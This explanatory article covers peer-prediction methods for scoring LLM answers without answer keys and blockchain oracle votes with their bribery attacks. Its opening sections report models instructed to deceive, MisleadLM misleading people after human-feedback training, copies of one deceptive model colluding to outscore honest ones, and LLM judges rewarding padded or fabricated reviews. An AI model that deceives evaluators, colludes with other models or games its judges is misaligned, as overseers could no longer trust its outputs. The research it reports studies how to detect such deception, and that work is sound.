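In a second set of experiments, Qiu and colleagues instructed some copies of a model to be honest and others to deceive, then tested how well peer prediction scores distinguished them. The participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts had between 135 million and 7 billion. For comparison, the experts also acted as LLM judges and rated each answer from 1 to 10. When the participants were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, predicting honesty from its ratings was less accurate than guessing at random. Peer prediction did best when the size gap was widest, including when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert. It also improved with more participants, and groups of three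 or more experts tended to do better than their best member alone.

Qiu and colleagues explain why a weaker expert, surprisingly, does better by comparing the expert to a juror who has to predict what a defendant will say, with the source as an informant. A capable juror can work out most of the answer alone, so the informant makes little difference. A weak juror has to rely on the informant, so honest testimony improves the prediction a lot and false testimony makes it much worse, which widens the gap between honest and deceptive scores.

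The results for particular pairs of models are less consistent than this account suggests. A Qwen expert with half a billion parameters gave the honest copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model the higher score on 80.3% of questions. With a 3-billion-parameter expert from the same family, the figure was 44.3%, which is below chance. Yet it was 80.6% for a 7-billion-parameter expert with much smaller participants. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to choosing an expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best, which is sensible but still requires some ground truth.

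To test whether the score merely rewards answers that resemble most of the others, the researchers used participants from three model families, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive ones, and the advantage of small experts remained. It also appeared with MisleadLM, a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without being told to deceive. The result therefore isn't just a product of the prompts used to make models lie.

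### Which answers the score gets right

A score that detects lying does not necessarily identify correct answers. Qiu and colleagues compared average scores with average accuracy for Llama models of three sizes in each domain. The correlation was 0.50 overall, 0.80 in mathematics, 0.82 in biology and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so higher scores went with lower accuracy.

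They suggest that models' prior beliefs differ less in science and mathematics, which would bring those subjects closer to what the theorems assume. They also found that the method works better on questions that need reasoning than on those that need knowledge. Shared misconceptions could explain a negative correlation, because if most participants believe the same false fact, repeating it predicts their answers well.

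Even the high correlations are averages over whole domains, so they are weak evidence that the score picks out the right answer to a given question. The correlation between a single answer's score and its correctness was much lower. It was 0.19 with the best expert, which had half a billion parameters, and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert. An LLM judge of that larger size achieved 0.24. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low values to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome. That can't be the whole explanation, because a normally distributed score that perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers would still have a correlation of about 0.80 with correctness, and comparing it with a yes-or-no outcome can't turn a positive correlation negative.

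Peer prediction may work best where it is least needed. Many mathematics problems have a single answer that a program can compare with a key, while essays and judgements that cannot be checked this way are closer to the humanities, where the score was uninformative. But mathematics and physics also include problems that only a few specialists or strong models can check, such as the unpublished calculations that Chandra and colleagues collected. Peer prediction could be useful for such problems if several models can solve them and the evaluator cannot.

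Peer prediction offers less when only one model can solve the problem. If the other participants' answers don't reflect what that model knows, revealing it won't help the expert predict them, so the model has no incentive to reveal it. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their slides. Their remedy is a large and varied group, so that no participant can be sure it is the only one to know something. This might help against a model that is unsure what the others know, but it doesn't give the others knowledge they lack.

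### When half the participants are deceptive

The training experiment had one deceptive participant out of four. Qiu and colleagues also tried two and three, with Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, as the expert. A single deceptive participant scored lower than the honest ones. When two or three were deceptive, the deceptive participants scored higher, so an evaluator who trusted the scores would have ranked them first.

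The deceivers were copies of one model with the same instruction, and they answered without communicating. Presumably two copies trying to give a convincing false answer often choose the same one, or at least argue for it in similar ways, so one false answer helps to predict another. This similarity works like a shared cue that is easy to observe, such as an answer's length, which graders can report instead of its quality. Different models may also make the same mistakes without being told to deceive, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that such correlated errors undermine panels of LLM judges.

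This doesn't contradict the theorems, which compare equilibria and cover whether a single participant can gain by changing its answer. They don't guarantee that an honest minority will outscore everyone else in the same round. Qiu and colleagues tested both with a 360-million-parameter expert. When they changed only one participant's behaviour, it scored higher overall by being honest, even with three deceivers out of four. When they compared the scores of honest and deceptive participants directly, the honest ones scored higher with one or two deceivers, but the results with three were mixed. The direct comparison matters more here, because the evaluator uses it to rank models and the training method uses it to choose which answers to reinforce.

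Small experts therefore seem to offer some protection, though the evidence comes from groups of four copies of one model. To counter collusion, Qiu and colleagues again propose a larger and more varied group, possibly with human participants. In the slides, they call their answers to collusion and to private knowledge "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

### Paying models to grade one another

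Peer Elicitation Games, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses peer prediction to reward models that grade answers. One model, the generator, is told to give either a correct or an incorrect answer to a question. Three others, called discriminators, each report whether the answer is correct. Each discriminator's reward is the sum of Kong's determinant scores computed with each of its two peers. The generator earns a reward when the majority verdict matches the instruction it was given.

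After each round, an algorithm slightly raises the probability of the model outputs that earned higher rewards. It changes only these probabilities, not the models' parameters, so the method needs no training in the usual sense. The experiments used 10 rounds, with 8 questions at a time, and the final answer was the majority vote.

Chen and colleagues use Kong's result that honesty is a dominant strategy and add two theorems about play over many rounds. In the first, a model's total shortfall against the best fixed policy grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so its average shortfall per round approaches zero. In the second, the discriminators' policies converge to a unique, truthful equilibrium.

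The theorems rely on the assumptions that every policy stays close to a truthful one and that the rewards are well behaved in that neighbourhood. Without this restriction, the truthful equilibrium could not be unique, because discriminators would earn exactly as much if they all reversed their verdicts. The theorems therefore apply to models that start out nearly honest.

Another assumption is that the discriminators' errors are independent once the truth is known. Chen and colleagues argue that this holds naturally because the models run separately, but models that run separately can still have learned the same mistakes. One of the three discriminators, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was also the same model as the generator, so it was judging the kind of answer it would give itself.

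The table compares the accuracy of the final vote with that of the best single discriminator before the game and that of the best of four other methods that also ended in a vote. ARC has school science questions, MMLU has questions on many academic subjects, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions.

| Benchmark | Best single discriminator | Best other method | Peer Elicitation Games |
|---|---|---|---|
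| ARC-Easy | 90.43% | 88.61% | 91.78% |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.91% | 78.03% | 87.01% |
| MMLU | 62.72% | 59.98% | 70.73% |
| GPQA | 17.41% | 18.08% | 22.54% |

On MMLU, the two weaker discriminators improved most, from 42.38% and 46.23% to about 69%, while the strongest rose from 62.72% to 68.19%. The weaker models finished above the strongest one's starting score, so they did more than copy it. On GPQA, however, the method scored below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions. The discriminators knew least about this benchmark to begin with, and the game could not make up for that.

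It is also hard to tell how much the determinant score contributed. One rival method rewards a generator and a discriminator for agreeing with each other, but none rewards the same three discriminators for simple agreement. Some of the improvement may come from letting three different models adjust to one another, whatever the reward.

### Judging reviews that have no right answer

Both groups measured success against answer keys. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) evaluates reviews of research papers, for which no key exists. Its score, GEM, compares a candidate review with another review of the same paper, which doesn't have to be particularly good. A language model estimates how much reading the candidate raises the log-probability of the other review, as in Qiu and colleagues' formula.

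One review can help predict another just because they share a style or a topic. To try to remove these cues, the researchers first have a language model summarise both reviews in a standard style. A second version, GEM-S, also shows the evaluating model the paper's abstract before it makes either prediction, so that a review gets no credit for what could be predicted from the abstract alone.

The precautions seem to help. In one test, an instructor graded about 180 of the students' reviews of each other's project proposals. The correlation with the instructor's grades was 0.300 for the raw score, 0.431 for GEM and 0.479 for GEM-S. It was higher, at 0.537, for OpenAI's GPT-4o acting as an LLM judge with a list of criteria.

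The other tests needed no grades. Nobody can say what the correct review of a paper is, but deleting half of a review's sentences should make it less informative, and adding filler shouldn't make it better. Xu and colleagues made such changes to human reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The table shows the average change in score, in standard deviations.

| Change to the review | GPT-4o as judge | GEM-S |
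|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −1.29 | −0.41 |
| Delete them and let GPT-4o fill the gaps | −0.42 | −0.21 |
| Substitute a review based only on the abstract | +0.72 | −0.57 |
| Have GPT-4o rephrase it | +0.19 | −0.05 |
| Add meaningless filler | +0.11 | −0.07 |

The judge was more sensitive than GEM-S to missing sentences, but it gave higher scores to reviews a model had made up from the abstract alone than to real human reviews. It also gave higher scores to reviews that had been rephrased or padded. GEM-S's scores moved in the right direction in each case. When models have an incentive to game the score, this resistance to gaming probably matters more than a slightly lower correlation with an instructor's grades.

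The researchers then used the score to rank language models as reviewers. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same family, and several beat the human average on GEM and GEM-S. Human reviewers came first when the score also discounted the strengths and weaknesses that a paper's authors had stated. Xu and colleagues suspect that models restate these points, while people tend to leave them out. Which reviewers rank highest therefore depends on how much shared information the evaluator chooses to discount.

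The method also depends on who wrote the reviews used for comparison. Xu and colleagues warn that if GPT-4o wrote all of them, it might unfairly receive the highest score. This is a milder form of the deceptive majority problem, since a model can look informative simply because its peers are like it.

Robertson and Koyejo (2025) report similar results with a simpler test in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*. They show a language model two responses and ask whether both are about the same source, such as the same document. The score is the share of matching pairs the model recognises plus the share of mismatched pairs it rejects, minus 1. This is J, the measure of a checker's usefulness in training, applied here to judging whether two texts belong together. The test doesn't require the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide.

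Robertson and Koyejo attacked the evaluations by altering responses to earn undeserved scores, and measured how often each method still ranked a faithful response above a problematic one. Random guessing would give 0.5. Their method scored between 0.70 and 0.77, and LLM judges between 0.54 and 0.67. They call the result a sign that information has survived, not a general measure of quality, and note that participants could defeat the method by adding the same useless material to their responses.

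A larger comparison by some of the researchers behind GEM, *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, August 2026), confirms the main contrast. It tested scores on seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. LLM judges agreed best with human ratings but were easier to manipulate than scores based on mutual information. The most robust score was a new one that breaks each text into separate statements before comparing them. However, the researchers altered only the candidate text and not the text it was compared with, so the tests cover a single manipulator among unaltered peers but not peers that have the same fault.

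## How does a vote on the truth work when voters are paid to agree?

Blockchain programs can hold money and pay it out by fixed rules, but they often need facts that they can't check, such as who won an election or how warm it is in Berlin. They need an oracle, a mechanism that reports such facts to them. If a company ran the oracle, everyone would have to trust that company, so several projects instead hold a vote and reward voters in the majority. This resembles output agreement, except that the program compares each report with the majority instead of with a single peer's report.

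### Why voters might choose the truth

The Schelling point is named after the economist Thomas Schelling. *SchellingCoin* (Buterin, 2014) illustrates the idea with two prisoners in separate rooms. Both receive the same list of eight numbers: 14237, 59049, 76241, 81259, 90215, 100000, 132156 and 157604. The guards will release them only if they pick the same number. Random choices would match one time in eight, but most people pick 100000 because it looks special and they expect the other prisoner to think so too.

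Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, suggested that the truth could stand out in the same way. In his SchellingCoin scheme, voters report a number, such as the current price of Ethereum's currency. The program takes the median as the answer and rewards everyone whose report falls in the middle half. A voter who can't see the other reports has no better guess about them than the true price. Buterin compares this to police questioning suspects separately, since suspects can agree easily by telling the truth but would all have to think of the same lie to agree on a false story.

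*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a simpler version for yes-or-no questions, in which voters receive a reward P for voting with the majority.

| | Majority votes for the truth | Majority votes for the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Voter chooses the truth | P | 0 |
| Voter chooses the falsehood | 0 | P |

Suppose each voter is paid P for voting with the winning side. If a voter thinks the truth will win with probability q, voting for it earns her qP on average and voting against it earns (1 − q)P. She earns more by voting for the truth only if q is above one half. Everyone voting truthfully is an equilibrium, but so is everyone voting falsely, and both pay the same. Which one occurs depends on how voters expect each other to vote.

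If voters also lose D for voting with the minority, a true vote earns qP − (1 − q)D on average and a false vote earns (1 − q)P − qD, so the truth still pays better only when q is above one half. The penalty does make random voting less attractive, since a coin toss earns (P − D)/2 on average, which is zero if the penalty equals the reward.

Voters may also agree on something that is usually close to the truth instead of the truth itself. Buterin (2014), in *Advanced Contract Programming Example*, supposes that Mt. Gox is the most popular exchange and that all voters take their price from it. If hackers attacked Mt. Gox and the price there collapsed, voters might keep reporting that price because each expected the others to. The Mt. Gox price would then be no better a guide to the truth than the length of an answer, which graders can use to agree with each other in peer prediction.

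If votes were public from the start, late voters could copy early ones, so SchellingCoin has two phases. In the first, each voter submits a hash of her vote, a short code that anyone can compute from the vote but nobody can reverse. In the second, she reveals the vote and the program checks it against the hash. The hash also covers a random number, because otherwise anyone could hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matched. It covers the voter's address too, so that others can't submit her hash as their own. The hash hides her vote only if she wants it hidden, though, because she can prove how she voted by disclosing her vote and her random number (Schuh 2026, *Accord*).

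If every account had one vote, one person could also get a thousand votes by opening a thousand fake accounts. Buterin's second version weights each vote by the deposit behind it, so splitting a deposit across accounts gains nothing. In his example, a deposit of 1,000,000 units returns 1,000,090 to a voter near the median and 999,970 to one further away.

Weighting by deposit gives the most influence to whoever has the most money. Anyone with more than half of the votes can choose the answer. Buterin thought a coalition with 49% could probably do so too, by announcing a false value that others would follow for fear of being left in the minority. He thought a coalition with 1% would fail. A year later he described an attack in which a credible promise of bribes might be enough.

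### A disputed claim at UMA

UMA is an oracle that settles prediction markets on Polymarket, a site where people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose people are trading on whether a minister will resign by the end of June. A newspaper reports that she has offered to resign, and Ana proposes "yes" as the outcome. Ana has to post a bond, which she loses if her proposal turns out to be wrong. According to Polymarket, the bond is typically $750, and anyone who disagrees has two hours to object. If nobody does, the market pays the holders of "yes" shares, and Ana gets her bond back with a small reward ($5 in the example in Polymarket Guide's *How Do Markets Resolve?*).

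Ben thinks that offering to resign isn't the same as resigning, so he posts $750 and disputes the proposal. On Polymarket, a first dispute only opens a new round of proposals. Carla then proposes "yes" again and Dan disputes it, each posting $750. This second dispute sends the market's outcome to a vote by holders of UMA's token. Ana and Ben's dispute still goes to a vote too, but the result settles only their round, according to OpenZeppelin, a security company that in July 2026 audited the contracts connecting UMA to Polymarket. The reset is presumably meant to stop one person with $750 from holding up a market for days. An undisputed market settles about two hours after the proposal, while one that goes to a vote takes four to six days.

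People first debate the evidence for a day or two on UMA's Discord server. Voters then have 24 hours to submit their hashed votes and another 24 to reveal them. Each token that a holder has staked, or deposited with UMA, counts as one vote. UMA requires 65% of all staked tokens to support the same answer. Staked tokens that aren't used to vote therefore count against every answer, and anyone with more than 35% of the stake can block a decision. When UMA introduced the present system in 2023, a decision also required votes from at least 5 million tokens, according to UMA's *DVM 2.0*. A vote that falls short moves to the next round, and after four such moves anyone can delete the request, so voters can get rid of spam by ignoring it.

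If the vote goes against Carla, she loses her $750. Polymarket says that the winner recovers the bond and receives half of the loser's, so Dan gets $1,125. Polymarket Guide puts his gain at $250 instead of $375. With a gain of $375, a dispute is worth the risk only if the chance of winning, p, satisfies

375p > 750(1 − p),

which means that Dan must be more than two-thirds sure. Proposers need to be much surer. Ignoring the possible gain from a dispute, someone who risks $750 for a $5 reward has to be right more than 99.3% of the time. The bonds therefore discourage careless proposals and frivolous disputes by people who only want the fees. They would hardly deter a trader who stands to gain $100,000 from the outcome.

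The process also depends more on trusted operators than this outline suggests. The version of the oracle that OpenZeppelin describes lets administrators restrict who may propose an outcome, change the bonds and control who finalises a result, although Polymarket says that anyone can propose. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, warns that the public description doesn't establish who could propose outcomes in any particular past market.

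After the vote, UMA takes part of the stake of everyone who voted with the minority or didn't vote, and gives it to the majority. At launch, this penalty, called slashing, was 0.1% of the stake for each minority or missed vote. Suppose voters have staked 20 million tokens. Holders of 16 million vote "no", holders of 1 million vote "yes", and holders of 3 million don't vote. UMA takes 4,000 tokens from the last two groups and shares them among the first. A holder of 10,000 tokens gains 2.5 by voting with the majority and loses 10 by voting against it or not voting. UMA also pays a steady reward for staking, and it set the penalty so that someone who missed every vote would earn about nothing.

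These payments get lazy holders to vote but not to check the facts. A voter who reads the debate and guesses which side is ahead earns as much as one who investigates. Hashing conceals the votes, but many voters may have already stated their opinions in public. UMA's voters therefore know much more about each other's views than SchellingCoin's were supposed to.

### Small juries and larger appeals

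At UMA, every staker is supposed to vote on every dispute. Kleros, an arbitration service on Ethereum, uses a small random jury instead. Schuh reports that Kleros has settled more than 1,000 disputes since 2019. Jurors stake tokens in a court for a particular kind of case, and the program draws them in proportion to their stake, so splitting tokens among several accounts doesn't get anyone more seats. A large holder can, however, receive several votes on the same jury. Jurors submit hashed votes and then reveal them, and the most popular answer wins. Jurors who chose it earn fees and the stakes that the others lose.

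Schuh's own system, Accord, copies these incentives. In his example, a client refuses to pay a developer $2,000, and three jurors who have each staked at least 1,000 tokens hear the case. Two side with the client and earn $7 each, plus a share of the 200 tokens that the third juror loses. The penalty is 20% of the required stake, compared with UMA's 0.1%.

Anyone who thinks a Kleros jury got it wrong can pay for an appeal. If the first jury had N members, the next has 2N + 1, so a jury of 3 grows to 7, then 15, then 31. Each appeal makes the jury more expensive to bribe and may also make it more accurate, depending on how good the individual jurors are. The table uses a formula from Schuh for the probability that the majority is right, assuming that jurors vote honestly and make mistakes independently.

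| Jurors | Each is right 70% of the time | Each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 7 | 87% | 29% |
| 15 | 95% | 21% |
| 31 | 99% | 13% |

Appeals to larger juries correct the occasional bad jury, but they make a wrong ruling more likely when most people misunderstand the question. Jurors who read the same misleading evidence don't make independent mistakes, so a jury of 31 may be much less reliable than its size suggests. In Accord, the final ruling decides which jurors earn fees in every round, so an early juror who expects an appeal has to predict what a later, larger jury will think.

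### Augur's rising bonds and its fork

Augur is an older prediction market with its own token, REP. According to its white paper, *Augur* (2015), the creator of each market names a reporter, who has 24 hours to state the outcome. Other REP holders can dispute this by staking REP on a different outcome, and many people can contribute to a single stake. When the market closes, holders who staked on the final outcome in a successful dispute earn 40% on their stake. Augur pays them from the stakes lost on other outcomes, after destroying 20% of those stakes.

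Each successful dispute has to put twice as much stake behind the new outcome as there is behind all the others, so that 80% of the losing stake equals 40% of the winning stake. The bonds soon double from one dispute to the next. If the first reporter stakes 100 REP on "yes", switching to "no" takes 200 REP. Switching back takes another 300, and the following disputes take 600, 1,200 and 2,400. Once a bond reaches 0.02% of all REP, or 2,200 of the 11 million tokens, the next round has to wait for a new weekly window, which gives honest holders time to raise money. The twelfth dispute in this example would need 307,200 REP, which is more than 2.5% of the supply, the level at which Augur stops the bidding and splits the token in a fork.

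A fork creates a separate copy of Augur, called a universe, for each possible outcome of the disputed market, including "invalid". Holders have up to 60 days to move their REP into one universe. They can't move it again, and any REP left behind is permanently locked. REP already staked on an outcome can go only to the universe for that outcome. The disputed market is settled with the outcome of the universe that receives the most REP, and all other unsettled markets must wait, then move to that universe.

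At UMA, honest voters lose part of their stake if they vote with the minority. In an Augur fork, they keep their REP in the universe where the truth prevailed, even if most holders went elsewhere. *Augur* expects traders to avoid a universe whose reporters lied, and REP in a universe without trading earns no fees and should become worthless. Traders thus make the final judgment on the reporters by choosing where to trade. That judgment comes too late to help anyone with money in the disputed market, which pays out according to the majority even if the majority was wrong. In 2026 a market about NASA's Artemis II moon mission triggered a fork, which The Defiant's *Augur Unveils Augur Lituus To Solve Prediction Markets’ Biggest Unanswered Question* describes as a live public test of the procedure.

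### Keeping the vote in reserve

All three systems try a quicker method before a slower one. Buterin suggested something similar for long computations in his first post on SchellingCoin. One computer would do the work, and voters would check a random 1% of it, or only the parts that someone had challenged. UMA says it settles 99.8% of requests without a vote. *Augur* argues that forks alone would give correct answers, but a fork can take two months and holds up every other unsettled market in the meantime. The threat of a fork should usually be enough. If people expect a fork to end in the truth, anyone who stakes REP on a false outcome expects to lose it, so false reports should be rare and others should be glad to dispute them. The threat therefore weakens if people doubt that a fork would end in the truth.

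Someone also has to notice the false report. UMA's 99.8% is the share of requests that nobody successfully pushed to a vote, and some of the accepted answers could be wrong. Looking for errors earns less as false proposals become rarer. If one proposal in 500 is false, a person who checks them all and wins $375 for each false one earns an average of 75 cents per check. Augur tries to keep holders attentive by sharing fees with those who check in each week, even if they have nothing to report. Traders who would lose money from a false outcome have a much better reason to watch, so a false proposal is probably more likely to go unnoticed in a small market that few people follow.

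### What an attack has to cost

The security claim behind these designs is that corrupting the vote costs more than it earns. *Augur* states this most precisely. Let M be the market value of all REP, and let s be the share of REP that honest holders move to the true universe. An attacker has to move slightly more than that to a false one. If tokens there keep a fraction r of their old price, and the attacker can gain at most G from the false outcome, the attack loses money when

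sM(1 − r) > G.

*Augur* assumes that honest holders move half of all REP and that tokens in a false universe become worthless, so s = 1/2 and r = 0. A successful attacker could take all the money in unsettled Augur markets. Other betting sites may also copy Augur's results, and since nobody can know how much money is at stake there, *Augur* adds a margin equal to half the money in Augur's own markets. Under these assumptions, the total value of REP must be at least three times the money in Augur's own markets, and the system aims for five times. If REP is worth too little, Augur raises its trading fees to push the ratio back up. This requires the price of REP, which Augur gets from third parties it has to trust.

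The factor of three depends heavily on the assumptions. It would be six if tokens in the false universe kept half of their value, and twelve if it were also true that only a quarter of all REP moved to the true universe. The Defiant's *Augur Reveals Lituus Oracle Infra to Fight Market Manipulation Across DeFi* reports that a planned successor to Augur would make attacks more expensive by creating new tokens after a fork and auctioning them, so that an attacker would have to buy a dominant share twice.

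The market value may also be a poor measure of what an attack would cost. Late in 2026, CoinMarketCap's *Augur price* put the value of all REP at $6.5 million, which by *Augur*'s rule would protect about $2.2 million in bets. But the listed price had more than tripled in a day with no recorded trading volume, and the cost of an attack probably hadn't tripled with it.

UMA makes a less formal version of the argument. Holders have to wait a week to withdraw staked tokens, and UMA expects the price to fall sharply in that week if holders of 65% of the stake have voted for a false answer. Suppose the attackers' tokens are worth $26 million and the false ruling earns them $2 million. They lose money only if the price falls by more than 7.7%. A scandal over an election might cause a fall that large, but a wrong ruling on a minor question might not.

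*The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) similarly objects that, in both UMA and Augur, the fall in a token's price has no fixed relation to what attackers gain from a particular market and doesn't compensate the people they cheated. The paper proposes instead to require enough stake behind each vote to cover the possible gain from a false result, and to let anyone who posts a bond appeal to a trusted reviewer, who could take the stake of voters who supported a false outcome. This seems sounder, but it brings back the trusted judge that the vote was supposed to replace.

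Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* is more optimistic about UMA. It argues that an attack would lead other people to buy tokens and vote for the truth, since they would win the attackers' money. But at the 0.1% penalty, defenders who defeated an attacker with 10 million tokens would have only 10,000 tokens to share. Its stronger argument is that everyone who owns the token has a reason to vote truthfully, because the token loses value if people stop trusting the oracle.

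People will lose trust only if they can tell that a ruling was false. They usually can if the vote is about who won a football match, because thousands of people saw the result. When nobody outside the vote can check the answer, a false ruling looks the same as a true one, so the token's price need not fall.

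## Can a briber buy such a vote, and at what price?

Augur's and UMA's estimates of an attack's cost assume that the attacker must own most of the votes, but he could instead pay others to vote his way. In January 2015 Buterin described an attack on SchellingCoin, devised by Andrew Miller, in which the attacker pays nothing if the bribes work.

### A bribe that costs nothing

In the simple yes-or-no vote, voters receive P for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. A briber who wants a falsehood to win promises everyone who votes for it P plus a small amount ε, to be paid only if the truth wins. The table gives a voter's earnings with and without this promise.

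| | Truth wins | Falsehood wins |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for the truth | P | 0 |
| Vote for the falsehood, no bribe | 0 | P |
| Vote for the falsehood, with the promise | P + ε | P |

If the truth wins, a voter earns P by voting for it and P + ε by voting for the falsehood. If the falsehood wins, she earns P by voting for it and nothing by voting for the truth. Voting for the falsehood therefore pays better whichever outcome she expects. If every voter reasons this way, the falsehood wins unanimously and the briber owes nothing.

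The briber does need enough money to make the promise believable. Suppose there are 999 voters and P and ε are both 1, so he promises each voter 2. If the truth wins, at most 499 people voted against it, so he owes no more than 998.

Deposits raise that sum. Suppose each voter deposits 100 and loses it if she votes with the minority. The briber must now promise her 102, which covers the lost deposit of 100 and the missed reward of 1, and leaves her 1 better off.

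| | Truth wins | Falsehood wins |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for the truth | +1 | −100 |
| Vote for the falsehood, no bribe | −100 | +1 |
| Vote for the falsehood, with a promise of 102 | +2 | +1 |

The most the briber can owe is 499 × 102 = 50,898, about half of the 99,900 that the voters have deposited. Buterin credits Paul Sztorc with a version in which the penalty grows as the vote gets closer, reaching the full deposit when the two sides are nearly equal. Buterin suggests that designers might be comfortable assuming that no attacker has that much money. But a successful briber only has to lock up the 50,898 until the vote is over, so the attack costs him little more than the interest.

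Small penalties, like the 0.1% of stake that UMA took at launch, give much less protection. Suppose UMA's holders have staked 20 million tokens and all of them vote. If the truth wins with the required 65%, at most 7 million tokens can have supported the falsehood. Their owners would lose up to 7,000 tokens in penalties and miss out on about 3,800 in rewards. Leaving aside votes that end without a decision, a briber would need to promise a little over 10,800 tokens in total, while controlling the vote by owning tokens would take 13 million.

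### The voter who decides the result

These tables leave out the case where one voter decides the result. DanielVarga (2015), in *[LINK] The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)* presented the attack as a game with 99 players, and a commenter asked what happens if the other 98 split evenly. The same problem arises in the example with 999 voters if the others split 499 to 499. The last voter earns 1 whichever way she votes, because the briber owes her nothing if the falsehood wins. If a successful attack also harms her, as in DanielVarga's version, she does better by voting for the truth. A vote of 500 to 499 for the truth is therefore also an equilibrium, and it would cost the briber 499 bribes.

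How much this matters depends on how likely a voter is to decide the result. Let c be that probability, and let a and b be the probabilities that the truth or the falsehood wins whatever she does. If a false result costs her L and the deposit is D, voting for the truth pays better only when

cL > aε + b(P + D).

If the other 998 voters toss coins, c is about 2.5%. With the deposits above, she would have to lose nearly 2,000 from a false result, about 20 times her deposit, before voting for the truth paid better. If each of the others votes for the truth with probability 60%, c is less than one in ten billion. The deposit can also discourage truthful votes here, because a voter who fears that the attack will succeed has more to lose by opposing it.

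Buterin replied that such finely balanced votes can't survive the confusion and mistakes of real voters, and that he prefers to assume c is zero when judging a mechanism's security. That seems right for thousands of small voters. It's less convincing for a jury of three, where c is 50% if the other two vote by coin toss, or for a token vote with a few very large holders.

A briber can also win over the deciding voter by paying her more. Dal Bó (2000) proved this in *Bribing Voters*. In his example, three neighbours vote on whether to sell their shared green space to a developer, and each would lose θ from the sale. The developer promises slightly more than θ to anyone who votes "yes" together with exactly one other neighbour. If a neighbour's vote decides the result, the bribe more than covers her loss, and if it doesn't, voting "yes" leaves her no worse off. All three vote "yes", so nobody's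 vote is decisive and the developer pays nothing. The proof covers committees of any size and any voting rule short of unanimity.

To bribe voters at the lower price, the developer has to see how each person voted. Dal Bó shows that if the votes stay secret and the developer learns only the result, the price rises to slightly more than the combined losses of a bare majority. A secret ballot therefore makes the bribe expensive but doesn't rule it out. SchellingCoin lacks this protection because its voters eventually reveal their votes.

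### Can the voters fight back?

Voters could try to take the briber's money and still let the truth win. Buterin considers a plan in which each voter chooses the truth with probability 0.6 and the falsehood with probability 0.4. With 999 voters, the truth would almost certainly win, and each would earn 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 on average, compared with 1 if there were no briber. But anyone who abandons the plan and always votes for the falsehood earns 2, and once enough voters do that, the falsehood wins.

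DanielVarga objects that people who expect everyone else to reason exactly as they do would stick to the plan. He adds that this works best when the players know they think alike, for example because they are copies of the same program. Token holders usually don't know this about each other.

Dal Bó likewise finds that non-binding agreements don't stop the briber. Binding agreements can, if everyone who votes for the harmful option has to pay those who vote against it. But his voters know in advance which option is harmful. An oracle can't fine people for voting falsely, because the vote is how it determines which answer is false. It can only fine the losing side, which after a successful attack is the honest voters.

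#### Rival bribes

Someone who would lose money from a false result could bribe voters to report the truth. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, points out that the briber whose side wins pays nothing, while the other briber has to pay everyone who voted for the losing side.

Suppose there are no deposits, the usual reward is 1, and the rivals promise 20 for supporting the truth and 10 for supporting the falsehood, each payable only if that side loses. If voters were sure that the truth would win, they would all vote for the falsehood to collect the 10. They are indifferent only when the truth's chance of winning, w, satisfies

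w + 20(1 − w) = (1 − w) + 10w,

which gives w ≈ 0.68. The votes would then split almost evenly, so the loser would have to pay nearly 500 people. The post suggests instead that each voter would choose the side with the higher bribe about two-thirds of the time. That can't be an equilibrium with 999 voters, because that side would be practically certain to win and everyone would want to switch.

A rival therefore makes the attack risky, and an attacker who doesn't know how rich his opponents are may decide against it. But the advantage goes to whoever offers more, who may not be the person defending the truth. If a false ruling would hurt thousands of small traders, perhaps none of them will risk a fortune to protect the rest. According to a reply to the post, both sides in the takeover battle between Mesa Petroleum and Unocal made shareholders similar offers.

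#### Later rounds that judge earlier ones

Another defence is to let the voters in each round decide who deserved a reward in the previous one. The briber then has to corrupt every future round too, or those who voted falsely go unrewarded. Buterin finds two weaknesses in this. If the briber pays everyone in some distant round, voters in the round before it will expect false votes to earn rewards, and so will voters in all the earlier rounds. The amount he must promise is also finite, roughly the reward divided by the interest rate, because people care less about rewards far in the future. For a reward of 1 and a rate of 1% per round, that is 100 per voter, and a deposit of 100 gives the same protection more simply.

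Kleros uses a limited version of the idea. Its jurors gain or lose money according to the final ruling, after any appeals (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2021, *Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2*). The highest court's policy, which mentions p + epsilon attacks by name, directs jurors to look for signs that someone attacked the case in a lower court. A briber who wants a false ruling to survive has to make promises to every new jury. He can owe bribes to at most 1 juror in a jury of 3, 3 in a jury of 7, 7 in a jury of 15 and 15 in a jury of 31, so three appeals raise the most he can owe from 1 bribe to 26. Appeals help only if somebody pays for them, so Kleros encourages outsiders to fund them by letting them win money from those who funded the losing side.

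#### Honest voters

Some people will vote for the truth whatever anyone offers them. If 500 of the 999 voters are like this, the attack fails and the briber may have to pay up to 50,898. If he doesn't know how many there are, he is gambling. Suppose a false result is worth G to him and the attack succeeds with probability s. Even if failure always costs him the maximum, he makes money on average when

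sG > 50,898 (1 − s).

For a prize of 100,000, the briber needs a 34% chance of success, but for a prize of 1 million, 5% is enough. Honest voters therefore protect better against small frauds than large ones.

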